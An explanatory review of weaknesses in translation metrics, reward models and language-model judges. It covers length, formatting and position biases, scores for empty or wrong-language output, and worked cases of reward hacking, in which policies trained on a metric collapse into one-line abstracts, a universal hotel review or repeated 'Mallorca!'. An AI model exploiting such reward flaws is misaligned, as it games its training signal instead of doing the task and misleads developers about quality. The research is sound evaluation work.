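Metrics can do worse on naturally occurring errors than on planted ones. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) compared translations of social-media posts that people judged error-free with those that had severe errors. The translations with severe errors had a lower average human score (0.287 versus 2.326) but a higher average xCOMET score (0.743 versus 0.568). In 29% of the validation samples, xCOMET gave more than 0.7 and people gave 1 or less. The paper attributes this to literal translations, which stay close to the source's words but miss the meaning of idioms and cultural references.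 The two groups may contain different kinds of post, which could explain part of the gap, but a difference in difficulty alone should not make translations with severe errors score higher.

### Empty, copied and wrong-language output

*Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) tested several metrics on output that should score close to zero. The table gives average scores out of 100, with MetricX's scale of −25 to 0 rescaled to match. Every metric except CometKiwi used a reference.

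| Output | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 57 | 55 | 74 | 62 |
| The source, copied | 70 | 52 | 82 | 50 |
| A good translation into the wrong language | 68 | 83 | 86 | 88 |
| An unrelated sentence | 45 | 42 | 20 | 3 |

Tan and colleagues were promoting their own metric. Their table has no scores for ordinary translations of the same sentences, so it is hard to know how good a 74 from xCOMET is.

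*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of empty lines and real translations under the two older metrics, COMET-22 and CometKiwi. On 2023 test data, COMET-22 gave a real system's translations 0.80–0.86 on average and empty lines 0.34–0.39. An empty line outscored the real translation in at most 0.3% of cases. CometKiwi was weakest from German to English, where empty lines averaged 0.54 and outscored the real translation 1.5% of the time. Both metrics score empty lines too high, but they almost always rank a real translation above an empty line.

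The same empty string also got different scores for different sources. One reason may be that COMET partly learns what scores a language pair usually gets. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-Chinese examples, its average score for the same Chinese test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789. When they removed the highest-rated quarter instead, the average fell to 0.751.

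Developers can train away some of these failures if they know about them. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, added artificial bad translations to the training data and then counted how often the metric scored a sound translation above a damaged one:

| Damage | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24 (main version) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation written out twice | 38% | 99% |
| Part of the translation cut off | 58% | 96% |
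| Fluent but unrelated sentence | 88% | 99% |
| Empty output | 100% | 97% |
| Final punctuation removed | 66% | 82% |

MetricX-23 had scored the doubled translation at least as high in most cases. The researchers made the test examples the same way as the training examples, so these gains may not extend to other kinds of damage. The doubling is an exception, because they left doubled translations out of the training data and other human ratings were enough to fix it. xCOMET's low score for unrelated sentences in the table from Tan and colleagues probably also comes from its training, since *xCOMET* (2023) describes artificial examples that pair a source with a sentence about something else.

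Training a metric on a type of failure doesn't guarantee that it will score that failure sensibly. MetricX-24's developers gave empty translations the worst possible rating, a penalty of 25, in the training data, but in tests by Tan and colleagues the metric gave them an average penalty of only 9.6.

Output in the wrong language has remained a problem. MetricX-24 penalized it by about 3, the same as three minor errors. Zouhar and colleagues found that the drop in score depends on which wrong language the output is in. When the task was to translate into Russian, COMET-22 gave Russian output 0.853, Ukrainian output 0.797 and Chinese output 0.536. Even the Chinese output scored higher than a random Russian sentence, which got 0.463.

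*ACES* (2023), a collection of translation pairs in which one translation has a known error, reports a tau of 0.078 for COMET-22 on wrong-language errors. If there are no ties, COMET-22 scored the correct translation higher in 54% of pairs, hardly better than chance. CometKiwi's tau was −0.307, so it scored the wrong-language translation higher in about 65% of pairs. The character-overlap score chrF scored the correct translation higher in about 85%. CometKiwi's result is easy to explain, since its inputs don't specify the language the user wanted.

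Zouhar and colleagues recommend a fix outside the metric: running a language detector and setting the score to zero when the language is wrong. They also recommend a score of zero for empty lines. The earlier edition, *ACES* (2022), gives wrong-language errors a fifth of the weight of omissions in its overall score because other tools can catch them. That is reasonable when a metric grades finished systems with a detector alongside, but a metric used alone as a training reward lacks that protection.

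### The missing full stop

Metrics built on pre-trained language models still sometimes fail to penalize deleted punctuation, though the problem is much smaller than in ADEM. The main version of MetricX-24 failed to score the intact sentence higher in about 18% of cases, compared with 34% for MetricX-23. Training on artificial examples with the final punctuation mark removed did not help, and a version trained without them was slightly more accurate.

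Juraska and colleagues think the examples may have taught the model to score damaged text too highly. They made the examples by editing human references and gave each a penalty of 1, assuming that the reference was perfect before the edit. If a reference already contained errors worth 3 points, a penalty of 1 was too small. COMET-22 and CometKiwi show failures of a similar size in *ACES*, where their taus on the punctuation pairs are 0.673 and 0.765, or about 84% and 88% correct. These metrics usually give a lower score when a mark is missing, which is probably as much as we can expect for such a minor error. A policy trained on one of them would gain little on average by dropping its full stops.

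### Small edits, large penalties

To test for the opposite error, researchers start with a decent translation and look for small edits that make the score drop sharply. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, took about 19,000 German-to-English system translations from the 2012, 2017 and 2022 WMT benchmarks. They rescaled BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET so that each had a standard deviation of 1 on this set. They then used four search methods to edit the translations. An edit counted as a hit if it lowered the score by more than one standard deviation without making the sentence much less predictable to GPT-2, an older language model used as a check on fluency. The table shows the share of translations with a hit, as a range over the three years.

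| Search method | Edits | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | A language model replaces, inserts or merges words | 99% | 99–100% | 20–21% |
| Faster Genetic | Word substitutions | 71–76% | 75–80% | 12% |
| Input Reduction | Word deletions | 38–44% | 31–34% | 50–53% |
| DeepWordBug | Character swaps, insertions and deletions | 7–11% | 7–12% | 10–18% |

Replacing words worked almost every time on BERTScore and BLEURT, while COMET was most sensitive to deletions. Edits to single characters rarely worked on any of the three metrics, perhaps because a misspelling often breaks the fluency limit.

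Some hits were not mistakes by the metric, because the searches did not require edits to preserve meaning. In one example, "I don't have an oven, just a large pot" became "just a large casserole". COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations, and human ratings fell by 0.95. Huang and Baldwin therefore collected human ratings of how well 2,800 originals and 2,800 edited versions preserved the meaning. They counted a metric as over-penalising when its score fell significantly more than the human ratings did. This happened in 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and search method, compared with about two expected by chance.

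However, the comparison is biased towards that result. The searches kept only edits that sharply lowered the metric's score, and even a metric that is merely noisy will look too harsh on edits chosen that way. So the study shows that edits the metrics penalize too heavily are easy to find, especially for BERTScore and BLEURT, but it does not show how harsh the metrics are on a typical small edit.

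COMET's resistance to word substitutions also has limits. On the 2022 translations, the best of the three sets, its correlation with human ratings fell by more than 0.4 under CLARE and Faster Genetic, while BLEURT's fell by more than 0.2. Huang and Baldwin suggest that both metrics were trained on earlier, weaker translations and did not generalise to good translations with one small flaw.

They also tested BERTScore against itself, which requires no human ratings. They searched for edits where BERTScore rated the edited translation as nearly identical to the original, but scored it much lower than the original against the reference. Adding the word "good" to a sentence about Latin American music was one such edit. The searches succeeded on at most 5.8% of sentences.

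### Longer text, lower scores

Quality estimation can also give text a lower score for being long. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored careful human translations from English into ten languages, starting with the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments, and so on up to five. All the text was supposed to be correct, so the score should have stayed level. On a 100-point scale, where one minor error lowers the score by 4 points, it fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points for the quality-estimation version of MetricX-24, depending on the language, and by 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi.

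This assumes that the human translations had no errors. Kim and colleagues, who used the same collection, describe it as high-quality but not error-free. A single error in the four added segments would explain a drop of 4 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues have better evidence from the training data. Long translations with no errors were rare there, so the model could learn to predict errors from length alone. When they retrained the metric to predict errors per unit of length, the drop became smaller. Larger versions of MetricX-24 showed no consistent improvement.

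In a second experiment, which held the content fixed, the researchers had a language model paraphrase translations. They kept 1,759 pairs in which the two versions differed in length but two professional annotators had both judged them equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version higher half the time.

| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
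| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET | 52.4% | 53.5% |

With 844 pairs from English and 915 into English, the standard error from chance is about 1.7 percentage points. Only MetricX-24 from English and CometKiwi into English differ from 50% by much more than that. The bias also varies a lot by language. CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 76% of Japanese-to-English pairs but in only 42% of English-to-German ones. A general bias toward short translations is therefore doubtful, though a policy trained on one language pair could still face a strong one.

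MetricX has since switched to a new language model, Gemma 3. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, report that the new version significantly outperforms its predecessor at predicting human scores. MetricX-24 also clearly outperformed MetricX-23 but still had the weaknesses with language, length and punctuation described here. The new version is trained on the same family of public WMT ratings, so if long error-free translations are still rare in them, it may well still have the length penalty.

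## Are reward models and language-model judges harder to fool?

MetricX penalized translations for being long, whereas preference reward models have more often overrated longer answers. Developers now train and rank language models mostly with these reward models and with language-model judges. The best of them resist the crude edits that fooled ADEM, but length, formatting and answer order can still shift their judgments, and a policy can satisfy a judge's checklist without writing a usable text.

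### Length in reward models

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that people tend to prefer longer answers in the data used to train reward models. Some of that preference is reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more information. To test whether a model rewards length itself, researchers have to hold quality fixed.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for length bias using school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184, then padded the correct solution to about 477 words. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored each version of the correct solution above the incorrect one. Without a length bias, the padded and unpadded versions should score higher than the incorrect solution equally often.

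None of the five models passed. The oldest, built on a 2021 language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually scored the padded ones above the incorrect answer, so it was mostly rewarding length. With several newer models, padding made a correct solution more likely to score below an incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

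For training, the effect of length on scores matters most among answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues scored 64 candidate answers to each of 512 prompts and found a weak average correlation between reward and length, 0.10 in magnitude. On maths problems, the candidate with the highest reward was correct 62.1% of the time, and removing the models' sensitivity to length raised this only to 62.8%. This is a mild test, because a policy in training can produce answers longer than any of the 64 candidates.

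*Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods weakened the link between reward and length but lowered the model's overall accuracy. The methods also more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

### Rewording and reformatting

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests how well reward models handle edits that should not change which of two answers is better. It applies 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. Some edits are ordinary, such as paraphrases, typos and spaces around punctuation marks. Others are meant to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the better program and "good" to every line of the worse one. Most edits change both answers in the same way, so a penalty for ugly formatting should lower both scores and leave the ranking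 unchanged.

The table shows how often a reward model that they trained in the standard way picked the better answer.

| Type of prompt | Before edits | After edits | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Chat, harder pairs | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Paraphrasing did less damage than the average edit on every type of prompt except safety. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning slightly. The top public reward models also lost accuracy, and the one that did best before the edits no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 edits.

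A model can score perfectly on RewardBench's maths pairs without checking any maths, because the better answer always puts its result in a box and the worse one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one leading model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. It still picked the correct answer most of the time, so it was judging the maths too, but its original score had overstated how well.

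Some edits changed the scores a great deal without changing the ranking. These changes matter more in training than on a benchmark, because training compares a policy's answers with one another, and the policy can learn whichever wording happens to score higher.

Reward models also respond to smaller features of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features they exploit. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A hedge may deserve a slightly lower score, but a hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one.

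They also found that rewards depend on which language model's writing a text resembles. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical a text was of that model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in reward rankings.

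Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five reward models on a "style-conflict" set built from a large collection of people's choices between chatbot answers. The models picked the answer people preferred in 20% to 51% of pairs, and four of the five scored well below the 50% expected by chance. Because the researchers built the set around style conflicts, these figures don't show how often style misleads the models in ordinary use.

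### Length, style and position in judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with equivalent content, so the right verdict was a tie. In one set, the second answer was a padded version of the first, about 2.8 times as long. In another, one answer used markdown headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other was plain prose. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it picked the other one. A judge that always called a tie would score 0.

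| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown. To check whether markdown is easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. The four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the true human rate could be close to 73%, but not to 97%.

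Llama preferred long answers, while Claude appeared to prefer short ones. There were only 50 pairs, so the standard error can be as large as 0.14, and Claude's preference may be due to chance. Llama's preference is better supported. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, the same Llama model favoured longer answers about 10 points more than people did.

Soumik also tested whether the judges prefer a longer answer when the extra length adds content. Given a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, each of the five judges picked the complete one at least 88% of the time. So the judges that favour padding take content into account, but they give some credit for length when the content is the same.

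A judge's preference between equivalent answers may be only a tie-breaker. LLMBar is a harder test because it pairs a clearly better answer with a worse one that has some superficial appeal. With a simple prompt, the five judges were right on 66.5% to 83.5% of 200 LLMBar pairs, so they got between a sixth and a third wrong.

The evidence on whether judges favor the answer shown first looks contradictory. Soumik tested pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. He found a preference of at most 0.04 for any judge and concluded that the bias had become negligible. *PRIMEAPE* compared different answers in both orders and found a preference for the first slot in every language and on every criterion. In English, the judges chose the first slot in both orders 18.9% of the time and the second slot 2.2%. Those averages cover a different set of judges, including some weak ones,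 so they don't show that Soumik's five have the same problem.

Some of his other results suggest that the order of the answers affects at least one judge's verdicts. He asked each judge twice, with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 32.8% of comparisons. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and a score on each criterion, its verdicts changed less often with the order, and ties fell to 12.5%.

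Reward models score one answer at a time, so they can't give an answer a higher score for being shown first, but they can still be sensitive to order within a text. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option around a multiple-choice list, the models' results varied by 2% to 28% depending on its position.

Researchers who rank chatbots with a judge often correct for length afterwards, but the correction doesn't always change the result. When Wu and colleagues used a judge to compare answers obtained with two different reward models, controlling more strictly for length left their conclusions unchanged. The right correction also depends on the judge. A flat penalty on long answers would offset Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias toward them, but it would introduce a bias against them into GPT-4o's scores, which have almost no length bias to begin with.

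### A checklist reward and the one-line abstract

All of these tests use readable answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that some near-empty responses and even unreadable strings also received high scores. Even when the text is readable and the checker makes no mistakes, a policy can get an undeserved high score if the reward leaves out something that matters.

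In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) wanted to generate artificial biology abstracts that resemble real ones without revealing anything about any single real one. Their generator, a small language model, writes an abstract to match a description with eight fields (research area, organism, experimental approach, data type, research scale, any disease mentioned, sample size and goal). The noise they added during training for privacy reduced the share of fields the generator got right from 66% to 53%, so they tried to recover the lost accuracy with reinforcement learning.

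For each generated text, a larger language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) reads the text and fills in the same eight fields. The reward is the share that match the request:

$$R = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\mathbb{1}\left(f_k = \hat f_k\right)$$

Here $f_k$ is the requested value of field $k$, $\hat f_k$ is the value the larger model found, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise.

The share of matching fields rose during training, but the MAUVE score, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones, collapsed. The policy had begun to write single sentences, while the real abstracts average about 300 tokens. One 16-word sentence scored 8 out of 8. It said that the researchers had tested whether changing spatial memory formation preserves synaptic plasticity in fruit-fly larvae.

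The larger model's reasons for each match show how little text the reward requires. "We experimentally evaluated" was enough to count as laboratory work. "Synaptic plasticity" matched both the research area and the cellular scale. "Drosophila" matched the organism and the sample size, because a study of flies implies a number of animals. The request specified that no disease be mentioned, so the policy earned that point by not mentioning one.

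Each match can be justified on its own. Because the reward is a sum of separate checks, a text needs only a phrase for each field, and one phrase can serve several fields. The reward does not depend on whether the phrases form an abstract with a method and results. Once all eight fields match, adding more sentences cannot raise the reward.

However, they can lower it. When the larger model filled in the fields twice for the same real abstracts, its two sets of answers agreed on only 84% of fields. A real abstract checked against its own description would therefore score about 0.84 on average, compared with 1 for the one-line version. Full abstracts mention side topics and leave some fields open to interpretation, so the checker is more likely to misread them than a single sentence built around the eight fields. This probably explains why training favoured short texts.

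Checklists do not always have this effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes policies that wrote longer answers when trained on checklists. Over 90% of the checklist's weight was on things an answer should contain, and longer answers contained more of them. In the abstracts, one sentence could cover the whole list. In both cases the policy moved towards the length that satisfied the most items, whether or not that length suited the reader.

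Hu and colleagues fixed the problem by also training the policy to imitate the best-scoring full-length texts it had generated earlier. This preserved most of the gain in matching fields and kept the MAUVE score high.

### Which biases have shrunk

Language-model judges do clearly better than older metrics on some of the tests those metrics failed. GPT-4o rarely preferred text copied from the conversation to the human reply, while UniEval often did. GPT-4o also picked the better translation into English more often than CometKiwi did.

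Newer judges are also harder to mislead than early ones. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. They removed a superficial feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, for instance by padding the worse answer or formatting it more attractively. To test the effect of position, they instead swapped the order of the answers. The table shows how many of each model's originally correct verdicts became wrong. The last column covers up to twelve kinds of change, including false citations and a confident tone.

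| Model | Length | Formatting | Position | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (judge) | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (judge) | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini (judge) | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (reward model) | 22.2% | 46.8% | – | 20.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | – | 11.4% |

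Both Skywork models in the table build on Llama 3.1 8B, so the improvement from one to the other comes from how the developers trained them. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to larger and cleaner preference data. The best prompted judges did better than judges fine-tuned for grading.

The figures for the strongest models overstate the loss of accuracy, because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, so its accuracy over all 4,504 cases fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, a fall of about 22 points. Skywork-Reward-V2's accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

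High accuracy on ordinary pairs does not guarantee this robustness. Another reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B matched Skywork-Reward-V2's accuracy of about 83% on the unedited pairs, but the edits made twice as many of its correct verdicts wrong. *Scoring Rules!* (2026) similarly reports that judges whose scores correlate well with people's can still be manipulated.

Formatting bias has been harder to train away than position bias. Formatting changes misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often than any other change tested, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, strongly favoured markdown in Soumik's test. Both studies used judges released in 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may do better.

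## What does a translation model learn when it is trained to maximise one metric?

A translation model trained on the wrong metric can learn to ignore its input, unlike the policy that wrote one-line abstracts, which had to match different fields in each request. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to raise one of six metrics at a time. With two of the metrics, BLEURT and BARTScore, the models learned to write the same few sentences whatever the source said. Yan and colleagues call these sentences universal translations because they score well against any reference.

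### Minimum risk training

The usual next-word training goes by the name of maximum likelihood. Minimum risk training (MRT) works on whole sentences instead. Researchers had long used it on older statistical translation systems when Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to neural ones. It minimises the expected loss, or risk:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y) \in D}\;\sum_{\hat y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat y \mid x; \theta)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

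Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D$ for the training pairs of source $x$ and reference $y$, and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ for all possible translations of $x$. The loss $\Delta$ measures how bad a translation $\hat y$ is. If $\Delta$ is the negative of a metric's score, minimising the risk maximises the average score, which is the first term of the reinforcement learning objective. The formula has no KL penalty, so nothing in it keeps the model near its starting point.

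Nobody can add up every possible translation, so the method takes a small set of candidates $S(x)$ and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1:

$$Q(\hat y \mid x) = \frac{P(\hat y \mid x;\theta)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} P(y' \mid x;\theta)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model's probabilities affect the weight of each candidate translation. Shen and colleagues got their best results at 0.005, which gives the candidates almost equal weight. A translation a million times less probable than another still gets 93% as much weight.

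Differentiating the risk shows what training does to each candidate. Apart from the constant factor $\alpha$, the update pushes the log-probability of candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, by a weight

$$w_i = Q_i\,(s_i - \bar s), \qquad \bar s = \sum_j Q_j s_j$$

A candidate gains if it scores above the set's current average and loses if it scores below.

Suppose an English sentence about a town council has three candidate translations in German, one of which is a hotel review. The scores are made up, and $\alpha$ is 1.

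| Candidate | Score | Probability early on | Weight | Probability later | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate translation | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.023 | 0.90 | −0.005 |
| Flawed translation | 0.70 | 0.39 | −0.024 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Hotel review | 0.86 | 0.01 | +0.001 | 0.10 | +0.005 |
| Average score | | 0.762 | | 0.806 | |

Early on, the updates mainly favour the accurate translation over the flawed one, and the model improves. Once the model has stopped producing the flawed translation, its average score is between 0.80 and 0.86. The accurate translation now scores below average, so every update moves probability from it to the hotel review. By the end of training, the model always outputs the review and its average score is 0.86, only 0.06 higher than if it always gave the accurate translation. The model uses the same network for all source sentences, so an update that favours the review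 for one sentence can also make it more likely for the others.

None of this can happen unless the hotel review is among the candidates. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 translations from the model and added the human one. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, found that adding the human translation can ruin training, because the model learns to give almost everything a low probability and the human translation a slightly higher one. They left out the human translation and generated candidates with beam search, as Yan and colleagues did later.

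MRT had worked well with BLEU as the score. Shen and colleagues used it to raise a Chinese-to-English model's BLEU from 30.70 to 37.34 on their validation data. Two people then compared 100 of its translations with the ordinary model's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the MRT version in about 54% of cases and the ordinary one in about 23%.

### What happened with BLEURT

Yan and colleagues trained a standard Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, that was small even by 2023 standards. They covered both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, with 1.3 to 4.3 million training pairs per language. They first trained each model by maximum likelihood, then fine-tuned it with MRT on 12 candidates per source sentence, in a separate run for each metric, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric. The metrics were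 BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, a newer metric trained on human ratings. UniTE had two runs per direction, with and without the source sentence as an extra input.

Each run used the metrics outside its reward as held-out metrics. The table shows how much three scores had changed from their starting values, in percent, by the time BLEURT peaked in the runs that optimised it. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

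| Direction | Updates until the peak | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +14.96% | −100% | −435% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +28.97% | −96.77% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.19% | −51.22% | −8.02% |
| German to English | 100 | +0.36% | −1.27% | +2.58% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.65% | −7.05% | +11.99% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.29% | −3.67% | +0.98% |

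The model in the first row has the highest BLEURT score of the English-to-German models in the study, but its outputs had almost nothing in common with the references. Its most frequent output was two clumsy sentences praising a hotel's location and staff, with the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). This output appeared 689 times among the 3,003 test translations, and a version that differed only in one capital letter appeared 386 times. Together they made up about 36% of the translations.

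The first version scores 0.8693 against the reference "123", 0.8970 against "a", and 0.8341 against an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Google Research, which publishes BLEURT, describes a score of 0 as a random output and 1 as a perfect one. If the collapsed model's outputs averaged about 0.87, like these three, a 15% rise means that the ordinary translations had averaged about 0.75, more than a tenth of the scale below the hotel review.

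Translation into English did not collapse, but BLEURT scores hardly rose there and peaked within a few hundred updates, so the models had not changed much. They may never have encountered an English sentence that BLEURT scores too highly, so the result does not show that no such sentence exists.

BLEURT agreed more closely with human ratings in the translation directions where it failed, so that agreement would not have predicted the failures. *BLEURT Checkpoints*, the developers' page on the released versions, reports that the version Yan and colleagues used had a Kendall's tau of 0.520 with human ratings for translation out of English and 0.228 for translation into English. The developers had also tested it on German and Chinese but not on Finnish, where the damage was milder.

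### "Mallorca!" and BARTScore

BARTScore did worse than BLEURT, with a collapse in five of the six translation directions. The exception was Finnish to English, where BLEU fell by 7.87%. From German to English, the most frequent outputs were long strings of "Mallorca!", and the two most common strings accounted for 278 of the 3,003 translations. Another experiment that used BLEURT as the reward also produced repetition.

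BARTScore's average over tokens makes repetition attractive, because a language model that has just read the same word several times finds another copy easy to predict. Suppose the first "Mallorca!" has a log-probability of −12 and each of 16 further copies has −0.1. The average is

$$\frac{-12 - 1.6}{17} = -0.8$$

which could easily beat a sensible translation with a few unexpected words. Each additional copy raises the average further.

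That calculation covers only half of the score Yan and colleagues used for translation into English. The other half was the probability of the reference given the output. When they trained on that half alone, the model found universal suffixes, strings it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. For translation out of English, they used a multilingual version that predicts the output from the source sentence, and training with it collapsed in all three directions. The failure does not seem to depend on one version of BARTScore.

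### The metrics that did not collapse

Training on COMET, UniTE or BERTScore never caused a collapse, but COMET and UniTE did lower BLEU. The table gives the change in BLEU when each reward reached its peak, from the least harmed translation direction to the most harmed.

| Reward | Change in BLEU across the six directions |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.70% to −1.84% |
| COMET | −2.62% to −14.79% |
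| UniTE, reference only | −10.48% to −31.69% |
| UniTE, source and reference | −6.30% to −39.08% |

In each of the last three rows, the worst figure is for English to German. The ordinary model had a BLEU of 28.4 on that pair, compared with 24.2 after training on COMET and 19.4 and 17.3 after training on the two versions of UniTE.

Yan and colleagues suggest that these models learned to convey the reference's meaning in other words, which BLEU would penalise unfairly. This explanation fits the results of training on COMET quite well. BERTScore gives credit for similar words, so a harmless paraphrase should lower it only a little, and in the English-to-German run on COMET it fell by only 3%. In the runs on UniTE, BERTScore fell by 12% and 15%, and COMET fell by 4% in one of them, which looks more like a loss of quality. The study has no human ratings of the translations, so we can't tell how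 much readers would mind the changes behind these drops.

BERTScore's good record partly reflects how little there was to gain. The score rose by less than 1% in every translation direction and peaked within 300 updates. BLEU also gained almost nothing, unlike in the 2015 experiments. Yan and colleagues attribute this to their starting model, which they had chosen for its high BLEU, the highest of the available versions.

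### Why the models learned these sentences

Part of the explanation for the hotel review is the translation model's training data. Yan and colleagues found many similarly worded hotel reviews in the English–German corpus, and they print nine that all contain a version of "the room was clean and comfortable". A model that has seen many such sentences can easily produce one, so one turns up among the candidates even when the source is about something else. BARTScore's "Mallorca!" came from a model trained on the same corpus, and a holiday island is an unsurprising output after training on a lot of travel text.

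The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The paper doesn't count the reviews or retrain the model without them, which would have tested the idea directly. The reviews also explain the universal translation's topic better than its wording. It doesn't mention a clean room, and a hotel guest is unlikely to have written "hilfehilfsbereit", so much of the phrasing probably came from the search for a higher BLEURT score. The English-to-Chinese model also collapsed, after training on a different corpus, but the paper shows none of its outputs.

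Training favours an easy sentence only if it also scores highly. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT overrates hotel reviews because its training data come from the translation corpus. That is doubtful, because the human ratings used to train BLEURT are of news translations, according to Sellam and colleagues. The version in this study was also trained on later ratings from the same yearly benchmark, for a total of about 430,000.

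BLEURT's developers had tried to prepare it for terrible output. *BLEURT Checkpoints* describes about 160,000 artificial examples, including "catastrophic" ones made from randomly sampled tokens. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) describes a similar version trained with randomly paired sentences, because lists of candidate translations often contain very bad ones. Training on random tokens teaches a metric to recognise random tokens, but the hotel review is mostly grammatical German with a few odd words, and training had selected it because BLEURT did not penalise it.

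The cause proposed for BARTScore's failure is that metrics based on generation favour text that is easy to generate. The case is stronger here because the proposed cause follows from the formula and predicts the repetition, and because the failure recurred with two underlying language models. Testing another metric of the same type, or a version of BARTScore that doesn't reward repeated words, would have strengthened it further.

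### Adding a second objective

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies, both on the English-to-German model with BLEURT. The first mixes MRT with the ordinary likelihood loss, or negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The likelihood loss is large when the model gives the words of the human translation a low probability, as a model that always writes a hotel review does. The loss is 0.7 per token at a probability of 50% and 4.6 at 1%. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a drop from 50% to 1% would add about 1.95 per token to the combined loss, while a gain of 0.12 in BLEURT would subtract 0.06 if the score enters on its usual scale, so training no longer favours the hotel review.

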